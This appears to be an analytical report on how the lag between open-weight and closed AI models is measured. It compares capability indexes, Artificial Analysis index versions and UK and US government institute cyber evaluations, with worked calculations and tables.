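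If a developer instead claims to have overtaken a closed model, a fair test would require the open model to win in 95% of the refitted indexes. Kimi K2.6 leads Grok 4 by 4.2 points but GPT-5 by only 1.6, which may well be too little to pass. If it passes only against Grok 4, the lag is 8.4 months, as in the first row of the table. If the errors are about the same in both directions, this rule would add around two months to the strict average, just as the 5% rule subtracts two. The May estimate would then be near eight months.

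The 5% rule has a serious fault when used to track the lag over time. Having fewer test results makes scores noisier, which produces more ties and so shortens the measured lag. A poorly tested open model therefore looks closer to the frontier than a well-tested one with the same score. If testers ran every open model on twice as many benchmarks, the measured lag would probably grow, even though the models had not changed. A strict comparison of scores does not have this bias.

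### Laying one trend on the other

There is a way to estimate the lag without matching individual models at all. The curve-shift method fits a line through the scores of each group and finds the shift in time that lays the open line on the closed one. Suppose that both groups improve by β points a year:

C(t) = c + βt

O(t) = o + βt

The lag L is the shift for which the open line equals the closed line of L years earlier, O(t) = C(t − L). Putting in the two lines gives o + βt = c + βt − βL, and so

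L = (c − o) / β

When the trend lines are parallel, the vertical gap between them is the same on every date, and the lag is that gap divided by the slope. The May 2026 gap of 8 points gives a lag of 6.4 months at a slope of 15 points a year and 6.9 months at a slope of 14. Using the full interval for the gap, 7 to 11 points, gives a wider range of 5.6 to 9.4 months.

That is much longer than the four months Epoch AI measured from the same scores. Most of the difference comes from the 5% rule, which applies to the lag in months but not to the vertical gap in points, where an open model gets no credit for coming close. Without the rule, the measured lag is six months, which leaves a difference of only half a month to a month.

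Rounding and the steps in the frontier lines could both account for some of that. A trend line rises a little every day, while the actual frontier rises only when a better model is released. A straight line from GPT-5 to Gemini 3 Pro reaches Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6 in late September 2025, 6.8 months before Kimi K2.6 was released. The actual line stays flat at 150 until Gemini 3 Pro appears, which makes the lag 5.0 months on the same day. The stepped lag then grows until the next open model arrives, and had reached 6.3 months by 28 May. The two approaches should give similar averages over many releases, but a five-month period contains only a few.

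The October figures disagree even more. GPT-4 scored 126 points in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, a rise of about 10 points a year. At that pace, a seven-point gap equals 8.4 months, but Epoch AI measured a lag of 3.5 months. Both the allowance for noise and the unfinished waits contributed to this difference. The large gap that followed GPT-5's release counted fully towards the gap in points but hardly at all towards the lag in months.

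Dividing an estimate's vertical gap by its lag gives the rate at which the closed frontier would have to rise for the two to agree. Comparing that rate with the actual one can reveal this kind of mismatch. Both of Epoch AI's estimates imply 24 points a year, far above the actual rate, while the strict version of the May estimate implies 16, which is close to it.

### When the slopes differ

The formula gives a single lag only if the two lines are parallel. Suppose instead that closed models gain β_C points a year and open models gain β_O. The vertical gap V(t) then changes with time, and so does the backward-looking lag:

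B(t) = V(t) / β_C

The forward-looking lag depends instead on the speed of the open models:

F(t) = V(t) / β_O

Suppose closed models gain 15 points a year and open models gain 12, starting 8 points apart. Open models are then 6.4 months behind if we count back to when closed models had the open models' current score, and 8.0 months behind if we count forward to when open models will reach the closed models' current score. A year later the gap is 11 points, and the two lags are 8.8 and 11.0 months. No single time shift aligns the two trend lines, so a program that searches for the best shift will return an intermediate value that depends on the period the analyst chose.

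The ECI data are too sparse to settle whether open and closed models are improving at different rates. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, the open-model score rises by 10.5 points a year from DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 to Kimi K2.6, but by 13.4 points a year if the starting point is DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025. The closed frontier gains 14 to 15 points a year, so the first rate would mean that open models are falling behind, and the second that they are nearly keeping up.

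When closed models start improving faster, the gap in ECI points also widens, even if open models' lag in time stays the same. Ho and colleagues estimate that the pace of progress roughly doubled in April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, or from about 8 to 15 ECI points a year. They treat this with some caution, because their method also reported accelerations in 38% of simulations that contained none. If the doubling is real, open models that stayed six months behind would have gone from about 4 points behind to almost 8, which could be misread as a longer lag.

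### The index for cyber skills

As of 26 November 2026, the latest lag estimate Epoch AI had listed for the general index was the one from May. It had published a newer one for a narrower index, the Cyber ECI, which combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks using a modified version of the ECI method. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a security flaw.

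On 16 October 2026, Barry used the Epoch Capabilities Index to estimate a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the index. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits. The fixes were already public but had not yet been delivered to users, and the work cost roughly $1,000 per release.

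The lag of six to seven months on the Cyber ECI, compared with four months on the general index, may not mean that open models are weaker at cyber tasks. The Cyber ECI estimate appears to compare scores directly, since it describes GLM-5.3 as scoring where the closed frontier once stood. If so, the matching figure on the general index is six months, and the two indexes barely differ. The estimates also cover different periods, since the general one is an average over early 2026 and the cyber one describes a single model in the autumn.

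Six to seven months before mid-October is mid-March to mid-April 2026, around the time of Mythos Preview's large jump in cyber skills. A jump like that makes the lag in months insensitive to progress, because any open model that scores between the previous closed leader and Mythos Preview gets the same date, whether it has covered a tenth of the distance or nine tenths.

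## Lags measured on the Artificial Analysis index and its component tests

On 23 October 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 3 points below the best closed model. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a version of the index with different tests, and the gap between the same two models widened to 12 points. Analysts have based several lag estimates on this index, and each estimate depends on the version they used.

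### How the index is put together

Artificial Analysis runs the tests itself, with the same prompts and settings for every model, and lets reasoning models produce as many tokens as their developers allow. Version 5.0.1 of its index, dated November 2026, is a weighted average of nine tests in four equally weighted categories, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

| Category | Tests and weights | What the models do |
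|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% | Office projects, tasks across business apps, questions about long documents |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% | Changes to open-source software, tasks on a computer's command line |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% | Research tasks on the command line, physics problems |
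| General | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% | Factual questions, with credit for not inventing answers, and hard academic questions |

Raschka (2026) gives the category scores of one model, Mistral Large 4, as 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7. They average 26.05, close to the official total of 26.0.

Most of the tests produce a percentage. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, based largely on comparisons between two models' work on the same task. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating and divides the result by 2,000 to get a number between 0 and 1. A lead of 100 Elo points therefore becomes a lead of 5 points out of 100 on the test and 0.75 points on the index.

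Artificial Analysis runs all the tests in its index itself, which avoids the self-reported scores that distort some single benchmarks. But AI models grade much of the work. On AA-Briefcase, the judges are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, used in panels of three to limit any bias towards a judge's own model family. Because all of these judges are closed models, a panel cannot cancel out a shared bias towards the style of closed models. Any such bias would make the measured lag too long.

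A weighted average and a fitted scale such as the ECI differ mainly in how they respond when the tests change. Suppose a new test replaces an old one that had a tenth of the weight, and a model that scored 90% on the old test scores 20% on the new one. The model's weighted average falls by 7 points. A fitted scale would produce a high difficulty estimate for the new test and leave the model's ability estimate about where it was.

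The blogger datamager noticed that the top score on the index fell from 69 in August 2025 to 61 about a year later, although the best models had improved from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6. Using archived leaderboards from four periods of the index, datamager found that a version change moved the published scores by 30% on average and by up to 50% for one model.

### The June 2026 calculation

The calculation by yaroslavvb cited earlier used version 4.1 of the index as it stood on 17 June 2026. Of the 324 open models on the index, 23 had beaten every earlier open model. Yaroslavvb calculated the backward-looking lag for each of the 23 on its release day. The longest lag was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3, which matched Claude 3 Opus in December 2024. The shortest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which matched Claude Sonnet 4.6. GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4.

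Comparing the lags on these release days can make progress look like a setback, because each release had just shortened the lag. V4 Pro came out 53 days before GLM-5.2, and the only open model that matched V4 Pro's score on the list Artificial Analysis (2026) published on 16 June was MiniMax M3. Unless M3 was ahead by a fraction of a point, the lag had grown from 2.2 months to 3.9 months just before GLM-5.2 came out, and GLM-5.2 then cut it to 3.4. A chart of release days shows only the 2.2 and the 3.4, so GLM-5.2 seems to have fallen further behind.

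The 23 records span roughly three years, so the average wait between them is about seven weeks. If they were evenly spaced, the lag averaged over all days would be about three and a half weeks longer than the lag averaged over release days. Uneven waits increase this difference because long waits take up more of the days. For example, waits of one and three months add (1² + 3²) / (2 × (1 + 3)) = 1.25 months, compared with one month for two waits of two months.

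The 9.8-month figure for DeepSeek V3 is the least reliable of the three. The tests in version 4.1 suit the models of 2026, so older models score near the bottom, where yaroslavvb warns that their ranking is noisy. Solar Mini, a small model, scored higher than several stronger models of its time, and yaroslavvb removed it by hand.

The ECI also ranks the models of 2024 differently from version 4.1. V3 set a record on version 4.1, so it must have beaten Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months earlier. Claude 3 Opus scored at least as high as V3, so it must have beaten Llama too. On the ECI, however, Llama is about a point ahead of Claude 3 Opus.

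### One index and eighteen measures

Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, uses the same firm's data to forecast that open models will catch up on 3 December 2026. Dborin is a founder of Doubleword, which sells inference (running models for customers). Such a company benefits if customers think open models are nearly as good as closed ones, but Dborin spends most of the post arguing against its headline.

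Dborin found that the lag on the Intelligence Index had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024. A straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026, about six months after he wrote. He repeated the calculation for 18 measures from Artificial Analysis, and their average lag was almost flat at just under five months throughout the period. The lag on the firm's coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but it had grown moderately on most of the other measures.

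Both results can be true of the same models, because the lag of an average is not the average of the lags. Suppose that closed models gain s_i points a year on test i and that open models trail them by L_i years. The gap on that test is then s_i × L_i points. If test i has weight w_i, the gap on the whole index is the weighted sum of these gaps, and the closed frontier on the index rises by the weighted sum of the s_i each year. Dividing one by the other gives the lag on the index:

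L = Σ(w_i × s_i × L_i) / Σ(w_i × s_i)

A test therefore influences the lag in proportion to its weight multiplied by the speed at which closed models improve on it.

For example, suppose coding has a quarter of the weight in the index, and closed models gain 40 points a year on coding and 10 on each of the other tests. The coding lag then has 57% of the weight in the index lag. If the lag falls from 15 months to 1.5 on coding and grows from 4.2 to 5 on the other tests, the index lag falls from 10.4 months to 3.0. A plain average of the lags on 18 measures, one of them coding, is 4.8 months before and after these changes. These numbers are invented but close to what yaroslavvb and Dborin found.

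The plain average is also flawed because it counts every test equally, including those where scores rise so slowly that a small error changes the estimated lag by months. A company choosing a model for programming would learn more from the coding lag than from either average.

### What a new version does to the lag

Artificial Analysis issued nine versions of the index in 2026, counting patches, including four in September. When it changes the tests, it rescores current models, and an open model can then match a different closed model or no longer count as a record-setter.

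DeepSeek V4 Pro set a record on version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis index but not on version 4.0. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K2.6 a score of 54 on version 4.0 and V4 Pro, released four days later, a score of 52. On version 4.1, Kimi K2.6 has 43 and V4 Pro has 44. If yaroslavvb had used version 4.0, the calculation would not have included the 2.2-month lag, the shortest of all.

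A change of graders can also change scores. GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June. On 6 August, Artificial Analysis reported that more robust grading had raised scores slightly, and by 17 August GLM-5.2 scored 53, according to the blogger and programmer Willison (2026). Comparing its August score with June scores for closed models would have made the lag look shorter than it was.

Version 5 made a much larger difference. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported the older scores below on 23 October, and Artificial Analysis announced the newer ones four days later.

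| Model | Version 4.3.2 | Version 5.0 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 58 | 58 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 53 | 57 | +4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (closed) | 53 | 50 | −3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open from 4 November) | 55 | 46 | −9 |

When the Artificial Analysis index changed its tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 2 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra to 11 points behind it, and its gap with Opus 5.5 widened by 9 points. Tests with 35% of the weight stayed the same, and new or revised tests made up the other 65%. The gap with Opus 5.5 must therefore be about 14 points wider, on average, on the new or revised tests than on the ones they replaced (9 ÷ 0.65).

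Tests with private questions or answers made up 45% of the index's weight when Artificial Analysis introduced version 4.3, and 60% in version 5. The LessWrong study of 17 benchmarks found longer lags on private tests, so the heavier weighting may explain some of the change in the measured lag. But the new tests also cover different work, and the published totals do not separate the two effects.

The lag in months starts at the launch of the first closed model that scored at least as high as Kimi K3.1 Pro. On version 4.3.2, this appears to be Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched on 22 September, according to Reuters. The leading closed models from earlier that month scored only 53. Moonshot, the Chinese company that develops Kimi, published the weights on 4 November, so the lag that day was 43 days, or 1.4 months.

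The open model scores only 46 on version 5, so its lag is measured from the first closed model to score at least that much. GPT-6 Astra scores well above 46, and AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling it out on 3 September, so the lag is at least 62 days. Claude Opus 5, which led the index on 6 August, may also reach 46, since it was only 2 points behind Astra on version 4.3. If it does, the lag is at least 90 days.

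A more exact figure would require scores for older closed models, but many of those scores were missing. On 2 November, Raschka found version 5.0 totals for only 15 of the 87 models in his collection that had a page on the Artificial Analysis site.

Alongside version 5, Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time. It uses item response theory, as the ECI does. Raschka's estimate of a 64-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro is based on this index.

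| Index | Score of Kimi K3.1 Pro | Earliest known closed match | Lag on 4 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index 4.3.2 | 55 | Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September | 43 days |
| Intelligence Index 5.0 | 46 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | at least 62 days |
| Progress Index | 337 | a closed model from 1 September | 64 days |

Scores on the Progress Index can change too. On 20 November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models* listed Kimi K3.1 Pro at 341 points, but by early December Raschka reported 337, probably because Artificial Analysis had refitted the scale with new results. Such shifts affect the lag less than the gap in points, provided that the scores of the compared models rise or fall together.

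### The forecast for 3 December

In late October, Dborin's straight line looked better than he had expected. Willison wrote that no open or soon-to-be-open model had ever scored so high relative to the frontier. On version 4.3.2, only a few closed models scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the first of them was a month old.

The forecast still failed on all three indices. By 3 December, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open model, each lag in the table had grown by 29 days, to 72 days, at least 91 days and 93 days. The choice of version changes how far the forecast missed, but no open model is level with the closed frontier on any version.

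The date was also very sensitive to the last few data points. A line from DeepSeek V3's lag of 9.8 months to V4 Pro's 2.2 reaches zero in mid-September 2026, but ending the line instead at GLM-5.2, which came out less than two months after V4 Pro, moves the date to late March 2027. Dborin fitted his line to more points, but release-day lags change by a month or more from one record to the next, so a short series can't determine the date to within three months.

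His other result, the flat average of just under five months, would have been a safer guide. It correctly implied that open models would still be months behind in December. The 93-day lag does not directly test that average, because it comes from a composite index rather than an average over separate tests.

### Why this index and the ECI disagree

In June 2026, Haselhorst redrew a chart of the lag on the Artificial Analysis index using the ECI, and the result was noticeably different. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag shrank sharply for the most recent models. Haselhorst found this odd and suggested it might happen because a weighted average doesn't account for the S-shaped relation between ability and scores.

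The S-curve alone cannot change the lag on a single test, because that lag depends only on the order of the models' scores and their release dates. Converting every score from a percentage to an ability changes the distances between models but not their order, so the first closed model to match a given open one stays the same. The curve can matter when an index combines several tests, because an average of percentages gives little weight to differences in ability on nearly saturated tests, and this can change which model ranks higher overall.

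datamager's work is a partial check because it fits an S-curve to Artificial Analysis's own results. On the resulting scale, open models reached GPT-5's level in January 2026, about five months late, and the gap then narrowed. When datamager wrote, the open model Kimi K3 scored 1,846 points and the closed GPT-5.6 Sol scored 1,900, closer than the two frontier lines had been at any time since early 2023. At datamager's estimated rates of progress, 302 to 519 points a year, the 54-point gap equals one to two months. The recent narrowing therefore still appears after fitting a curve to the data.

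Missing models are a more likely explanation. The Artificial Analysis chart ended with DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. The ECI table from May had no score for V4 Pro, and Haselhorst noted that GLM-5.2 had no ECI score either.

A commenter replied that Epoch AI's own research agreed closely with Artificial Analysis. The published lags are similar, at 3.5 and 4 months from Epoch AI and 3.4 months from yaroslavvb, but Epoch AI's figures include an allowance for noise and yaroslavvb's does not. Without that allowance, the best open model on 28 May 2026 was about 3.3 months behind on version 4.1 and 6.3 months behind on the ECI.

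V4 Pro's absence from the ECI may not explain all of that three-month difference, because Kimi K2.6, the best open model with an ECI score in May, is only one point behind V4 Pro on version 4.1. The mix of tests probably contributes too. Tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps made up the largest share of version 4.1, at 34%. The lag was still shorter on version 4.1 than on the ECI, which leans towards mathematics and reasoning, so open models may not be closest to the frontier in those subjects.

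## Lags measured in tests run by government institutes

Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, tested GLM-5.2 within weeks of its release on 16 June 2026. They found it level with closed models that were between 4.3 and 6.7 months older. Each institute tests open and closed models itself, which avoids the mixture of testers behind many public benchmark scores, but several of the institute's own choices can still lengthen or shorten the measured lag.

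### What the tester decides

For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model's weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, to avoid any bugs at outside hosts. It used a version compressed to 8 bits per parameter because Z.ai, the Beijing company behind GLM-5.2, seems to serve that version to its own users. CAISI then reproduced two of Z.ai's published results, on GPQA Diamond and a mathematics competition, to check that neither the compression nor a wrong setting had weakened the model. Both tests consist of short questions, so the check could have missed a fault that appears only when the model works with tools over many steps.

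A token limit can favour open or closed models even when it is the same for both. On long tasks, CAISI counts weighted tokens. Each token the model writes counts as 1, each distinct token it reads adds 0.23, and every token it reads, including repeats, adds another 0.02. Repeats add up because a model working in steps rereads its earlier work at each step. For example, a run that writes 300,000 tokens and reads 500,000 distinct ones, but 20 million in all, uses 300,000 + 115,000 + 400,000 = 815,000 weighted tokens. CAISI's limit on its own software test is 1 million. If open models need more tokens than closed ones for the same work, they reach the limit sooner, and a tight limit makes the lag look longer.

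The instructions given to a model can matter as much. On mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that instructs the model to give an explanation, an exact answer and a level of confidence. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. A drop of that size would take GLM-5.2 from 98.6% on one of these tests to between about 89% and 94%, the range in which GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model, scores. AISI did not tune its set-up for the open models and says its tests probably underestimate them slightly, so its lag estimates may be slightly too long.

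Closed models usually run behind filters that block dangerous requests. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with those filters off, but left in place the refusals that developers train into the models. On cyber tasks, the closed models' scores may therefore exceed what an ordinary customer can get from them, in which case GLM-5.2, the open model, is less far behind for that customer than the tests suggest. A defender who wants to know when an ability might spread without any filter needs the comparison CAISI made. GLM-5.2's trained refusals probably lowered its scores little, since it refused none of the ten hands-on cyber tasks that CAISI checked for refusals.

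### Short tasks and simulated networks

AISI gave the models 70 short cyber tasks from its set of 96, chosen to allow comparison with models it had tested earlier. It estimates that 18 of the tasks suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 need one to three years of experience, 19 need three to ten, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, of up to 2.5 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February 2026, at all four levels of difficulty. AISI rounds the lag to four months, and the newsletter Import AI (2026) gives it as 4.3 months.

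AISI also judged DeepSeek V4 Pro comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older. Import AI instead places V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. The backward-looking lag would still be five months, unless another closed model passed V4 Pro's level between the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 and that of Opus 4.5 in November.

The simulated networks test whether a model can complete a long task on its own. AISI estimates that the 32-step network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and it averaged each model's progress over ten runs. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.5 there with a lag of 6.7 months, but AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few such networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks the security skills for the next step or has lost track of a long plan. If models are losing track of the plan, part of the 6.7-month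 lag reflects ability on long tasks in general.

V4 Pro did worse on the network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and already behind the best models at cyber tasks. Some closed model must therefore have reached V4 Pro's level even earlier, so V4 Pro was at least about seven months behind. AISI applies its headline range of four to seven months to both open models, but it fits GLM-5.2 better.

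AISI contrasts that range with the 6 to 10 months it measured, in unpublished tests, for open models released between January and September 2025. It makes this comparison when discussing the short tasks, where the new lags are about four and five months. The network result of 6.7 months falls within the old range, so the evidence that open models are catching up comes from the short tasks. The choice of models may also explain some of the difference. AISI picked GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro as candidates for the best open model on cyber tasks, and if the 2025 group included weaker models, that alone would make the older lags longer. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, using outside data instead of the institute's own tests.

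### The American scale

CAISI combines its results with item response theory, as Epoch AI does for the ECI, but it fits individual tasks where possible and gives them all the same slope. A model 400 points above another on CAISI's scale has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the lower-scoring model has a 50% chance, the higher-scoring one has a 91% chance.

On this scale, GLM-5.2's overall ability is similar to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, which is a lag of 6.1 months. Its cyber ability is similar to that of Opus 4.6, which is a lag of 4.3 months. CAISI used the same servers and statistical method for both estimates, so the 1.8-month difference comes from the tasks.

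Whether two models count as "similar" is partly a matter of judgement. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of the problems on one of CAISI's cyber tests, while Opus 4.6 had solved 46% in an earlier CAISI evaluation. An older closed model may already have reached 39%, which would make the lag on that test longer than 4.3 months.

CAISI also draws its frontier lines by country, so the distance between the two lines is not strictly a lag between open and closed models. CAISI adds a model to the Chinese line if it beats every earlier model from a Chinese developer, whether or not its weights are public, and an open American model would count on the American side. The distinction makes little difference for GLM-5.2, which CAISI says was probably the best open model from any country when it was released.

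### Level in mathematics, far behind in software

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored almost as high as Mythos Preview, a closed model with restricted access, in mathematics but far below it in software. The largest difference is on PortBench, a private test that CAISI built. A model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check whether the new version works.

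| Test | GLM-5.2 (%) | Mythos Preview (%) | Mythos Preview's lead on a 400-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6 | 99.5 | 180 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5 | 97.7 | 121 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.0 | −148 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 180 |
| PortBench (software) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 300 |

The last column converts each pair of scores into odds, assuming that all the questions in a test are equally hard. On the first mathematics test, where both models score near 100%, a lead of 0.9 percentage points converts to 180 points, as does a lead of 14.3 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified. GLM-5.2's lead on SMT 2025 is 148 points, but CAISI's standard errors for the two scores give an uncertainty of about 150 points. The uncertainty on PortBench is about 40 points, so the gap there is real.

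The mathematics tests are too close to saturation to show whether GLM-5.2 had caught up. The PortBench result is hard to interpret because PortBench is private and also requires much longer work than a competition question. Training towards public tests and a weakness on long tasks could each explain some of the gap.

CAISI's tests of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from November 2025, also imply different lags in different subjects, though CAISI gave no lag in months. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93.1% on SMT 2025, ahead of GPT-5, which was three months old and scored 91.8%. It scored 56.2% on SWE-bench Verified, below Claude Opus 4, which was more than five months old and scored 66.7%.

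### Eight months or two for DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, at the level of GPT-5. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The choice of tests therefore changed the model's estimated lag by about six months.

Sampling error is much too small to explain this. CAISI scored V4 Pro at 800 points, plus or minus 28, and GPT-5.5, a closed model from the same month, at 1,260. If GPT-5 was also near 800, the closed frontier had risen by about 54 points a month since August 2025, so a 28-point error would change the estimated lag by about half a month.

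DeepSeek had an obvious interest in choosing tests on which its model did well. CAISI may have the opposite interest, since it describes itself as part of an effort to secure and advance American leadership in AI. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek's model did worst. But it still had to decide which subjects to include and how much each should count, and it gave its five subjects equal weight.

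The effect of that decision can be estimated. When every task has the same slope and all models attempt the same tasks, a model's place on the scale depends only on its weighted total score. The table below averages the scores of V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 on the nine tests that CAISI reported for them. CAISI's full calculation also included older tests.

| Subject | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) | Share of the gap (points) |
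|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 32.0 | 46.0 | 2.8 |
| Software | 59.0 | 69.5 | 2.1 |
| Natural sciences | 82.0 | 81.5 | −0.1 |
| Abstract reasoning | 46.0 | 63.0 | 3.4 |
| Mathematics | 96.3 | 93.7 | −0.5 |
| Average | 63.1 | 70.7 | 7.7 |

Cybersecurity, software and abstract reasoning account for the whole gap. If CAISI had tested only mathematics and natural sciences, V4 Pro would have scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6, much as it did on DeepSeek's own benchmarks. Neither selection is neutral, but CAISI's includes the subjects in which the models still differ most.

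The abstract-reasoning test, ARC-AGI-2, accounted for the largest share of the gap, and CAISI left it out when it assessed GLM-5.2 two months later. This makes it risky to read the drop in lag from eight months for V4 Pro to 6.1 for GLM-5.2 as progress by open developers. Outside cyber, the two open models scored within about two points of each other on every test. On a cyber test, GLM-5.2 scored 39%, while CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score at 32%. If GLM-5.2 had only matched GPT-5, as V4 Pro did, its lag would have been 10.3 months. That is about four months more than 6.1, a large difference for such small gains, and some of it may come from the change of tests.

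### Kimi K3 and the rule for a completed run

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot was due to publish the model's weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives no lag in months. Hosting arrangements restricted the institutes to a small selection of tests, and CAISI placed Kimi K3 on its cyber scale using a single benchmark with 41 tasks, so the model's interval is wider than those of other models.

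Kimi K3 scored 32% on that benchmark and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's own report, published a week earlier, listed GLM-5.2 at 21.4% on the same benchmark, with a standard error of 0.9. Comparing Kimi K3's score with the older figure would overstate its lead over GLM-5.2 by about a third.

On AISI's 32-step network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole network in one of ten runs. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April. If a single completed run counts as catching up, Kimi K3 was only about three months behind.

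The result of that rule depends heavily on luck. One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of completing at least one run in ten, and would almost certainly complete at least one in a hundred. The best closed models in the institutes' earlier tests had finished six or seven runs out of ten, so Kimi K3 had matched the first success but was far less reliable than those models. Calculating the lag from average progress would avoid most of this problem, but it requires knowing when a closed model first averaged 17 steps.

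The news site The Decoder took the results as fitting AISI's range of four to seven months. They are compatible with that range but don't narrow it, because Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 and worse than the current leaders, and many closed models could lie in that gap.

The public record of CAISI's tests may also be incomplete. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a newspaper report that officials had told the centre to pause publishing its model reviews. CAISI still published its results for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in July.

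### Six lags for one model

GLM-5.2 is a useful case because many testers examined it. The table below uses a single release date for the model, so the lag depends only on which closed model each tester, or the developer, Z.ai, judged to be at the same level. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and the table uses Opus 4.7 as the match.

| Evidence | Closed model matched | Released | Lag (months) | Choice that sets it apart |
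|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | about 2 | Coding tests chosen by the developer |
| Artificial Analysis index, version 4.1 | GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 3.4 | Broad mix with many tool-using tasks |
| AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.3 | Cyber only, short tasks |
| CAISI, cyber scale | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.3 | Cyber only, different tester and tests |
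| CAISI, overall scale | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6.1 | Four subjects, including a private software test |
| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6.7 | Cyber only, long tasks |

Z.ai may have arrived at its low figure without inflating its scores. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes an independent run of Terminal-Bench 2.1, with the same supporting software for every model, in which GLM-5.2 also came within a point of Opus 4.7. On PortBench, however, it scored 18 points below the older Opus 4.6, so on that test alone it was more than 4.3 months behind. Independent testing can confirm a developer's scores without showing that the developer chose representative tests.

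AISI's two results isolate the effect of task length most clearly because the institute, the model and the general subject were the same in both. Moving from short tasks to the long networks added 2.4 months to the estimated lag. In CAISI's tests, moving from cyber to all four subjects added 1.8 months.

AISI and CAISI both matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 in their cyber tests, even though they used different tasks, token limits and arrangements for running the models. This suggests that hosting and prompts affected the lag less than the choice of tasks did, at least for this model.

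The 2.7-month difference between the lags from Artificial Analysis and CAISI's overall scale is harder to attribute to one cause. Both cover several subjects, and in each case one organisation ran all the models. But CAISI limits tokens on long tasks, while Artificial Analysis lets models use as many as their developers allow. The yaroslavvb calculation also required a closed model to score at least as high as GLM-5.2, while CAISI judged which model was similar. The mix of tests also differs, and probably has the largest effect, given how much it changed the result for V4 Pro.

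Some of the differences in the table also arise because the closed frontier line rises in steps as new models are released. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5, so the difference between lags of 6.1 and 6.7 months could reflect a very small difference in score. A match with Opus 4.6 instead of GPT-5.2 would cut CAISI's estimate of the overall lag by 1.8 months.

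## Announcement, first access and downloadable weights

The six estimates for GLM-5.2 all use the same release date, but many models have several possible dates. A developer may announce a model months before selling it, let a few partners try it first, or offer it as a chatbot before other companies can build on it. The choice of date can change the estimated lag by almost four months, even when the models and their scores stay the same.

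### Which date answers which question

| Event | What changes that day | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Outsiders learn what the model can do, but cannot use it | o3, 20 December 2024 |
| Limited preview | Partners chosen by the developer can use it | GLM-5.3, August 2026 |
| Chat access | People can use it through the developer's website or app | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, 1 August 2025 |
| API access | Other companies' programs can send it requests | o1, 17 December 2024 |
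| Published weights | Anyone can copy it, run it and modify it | DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 |

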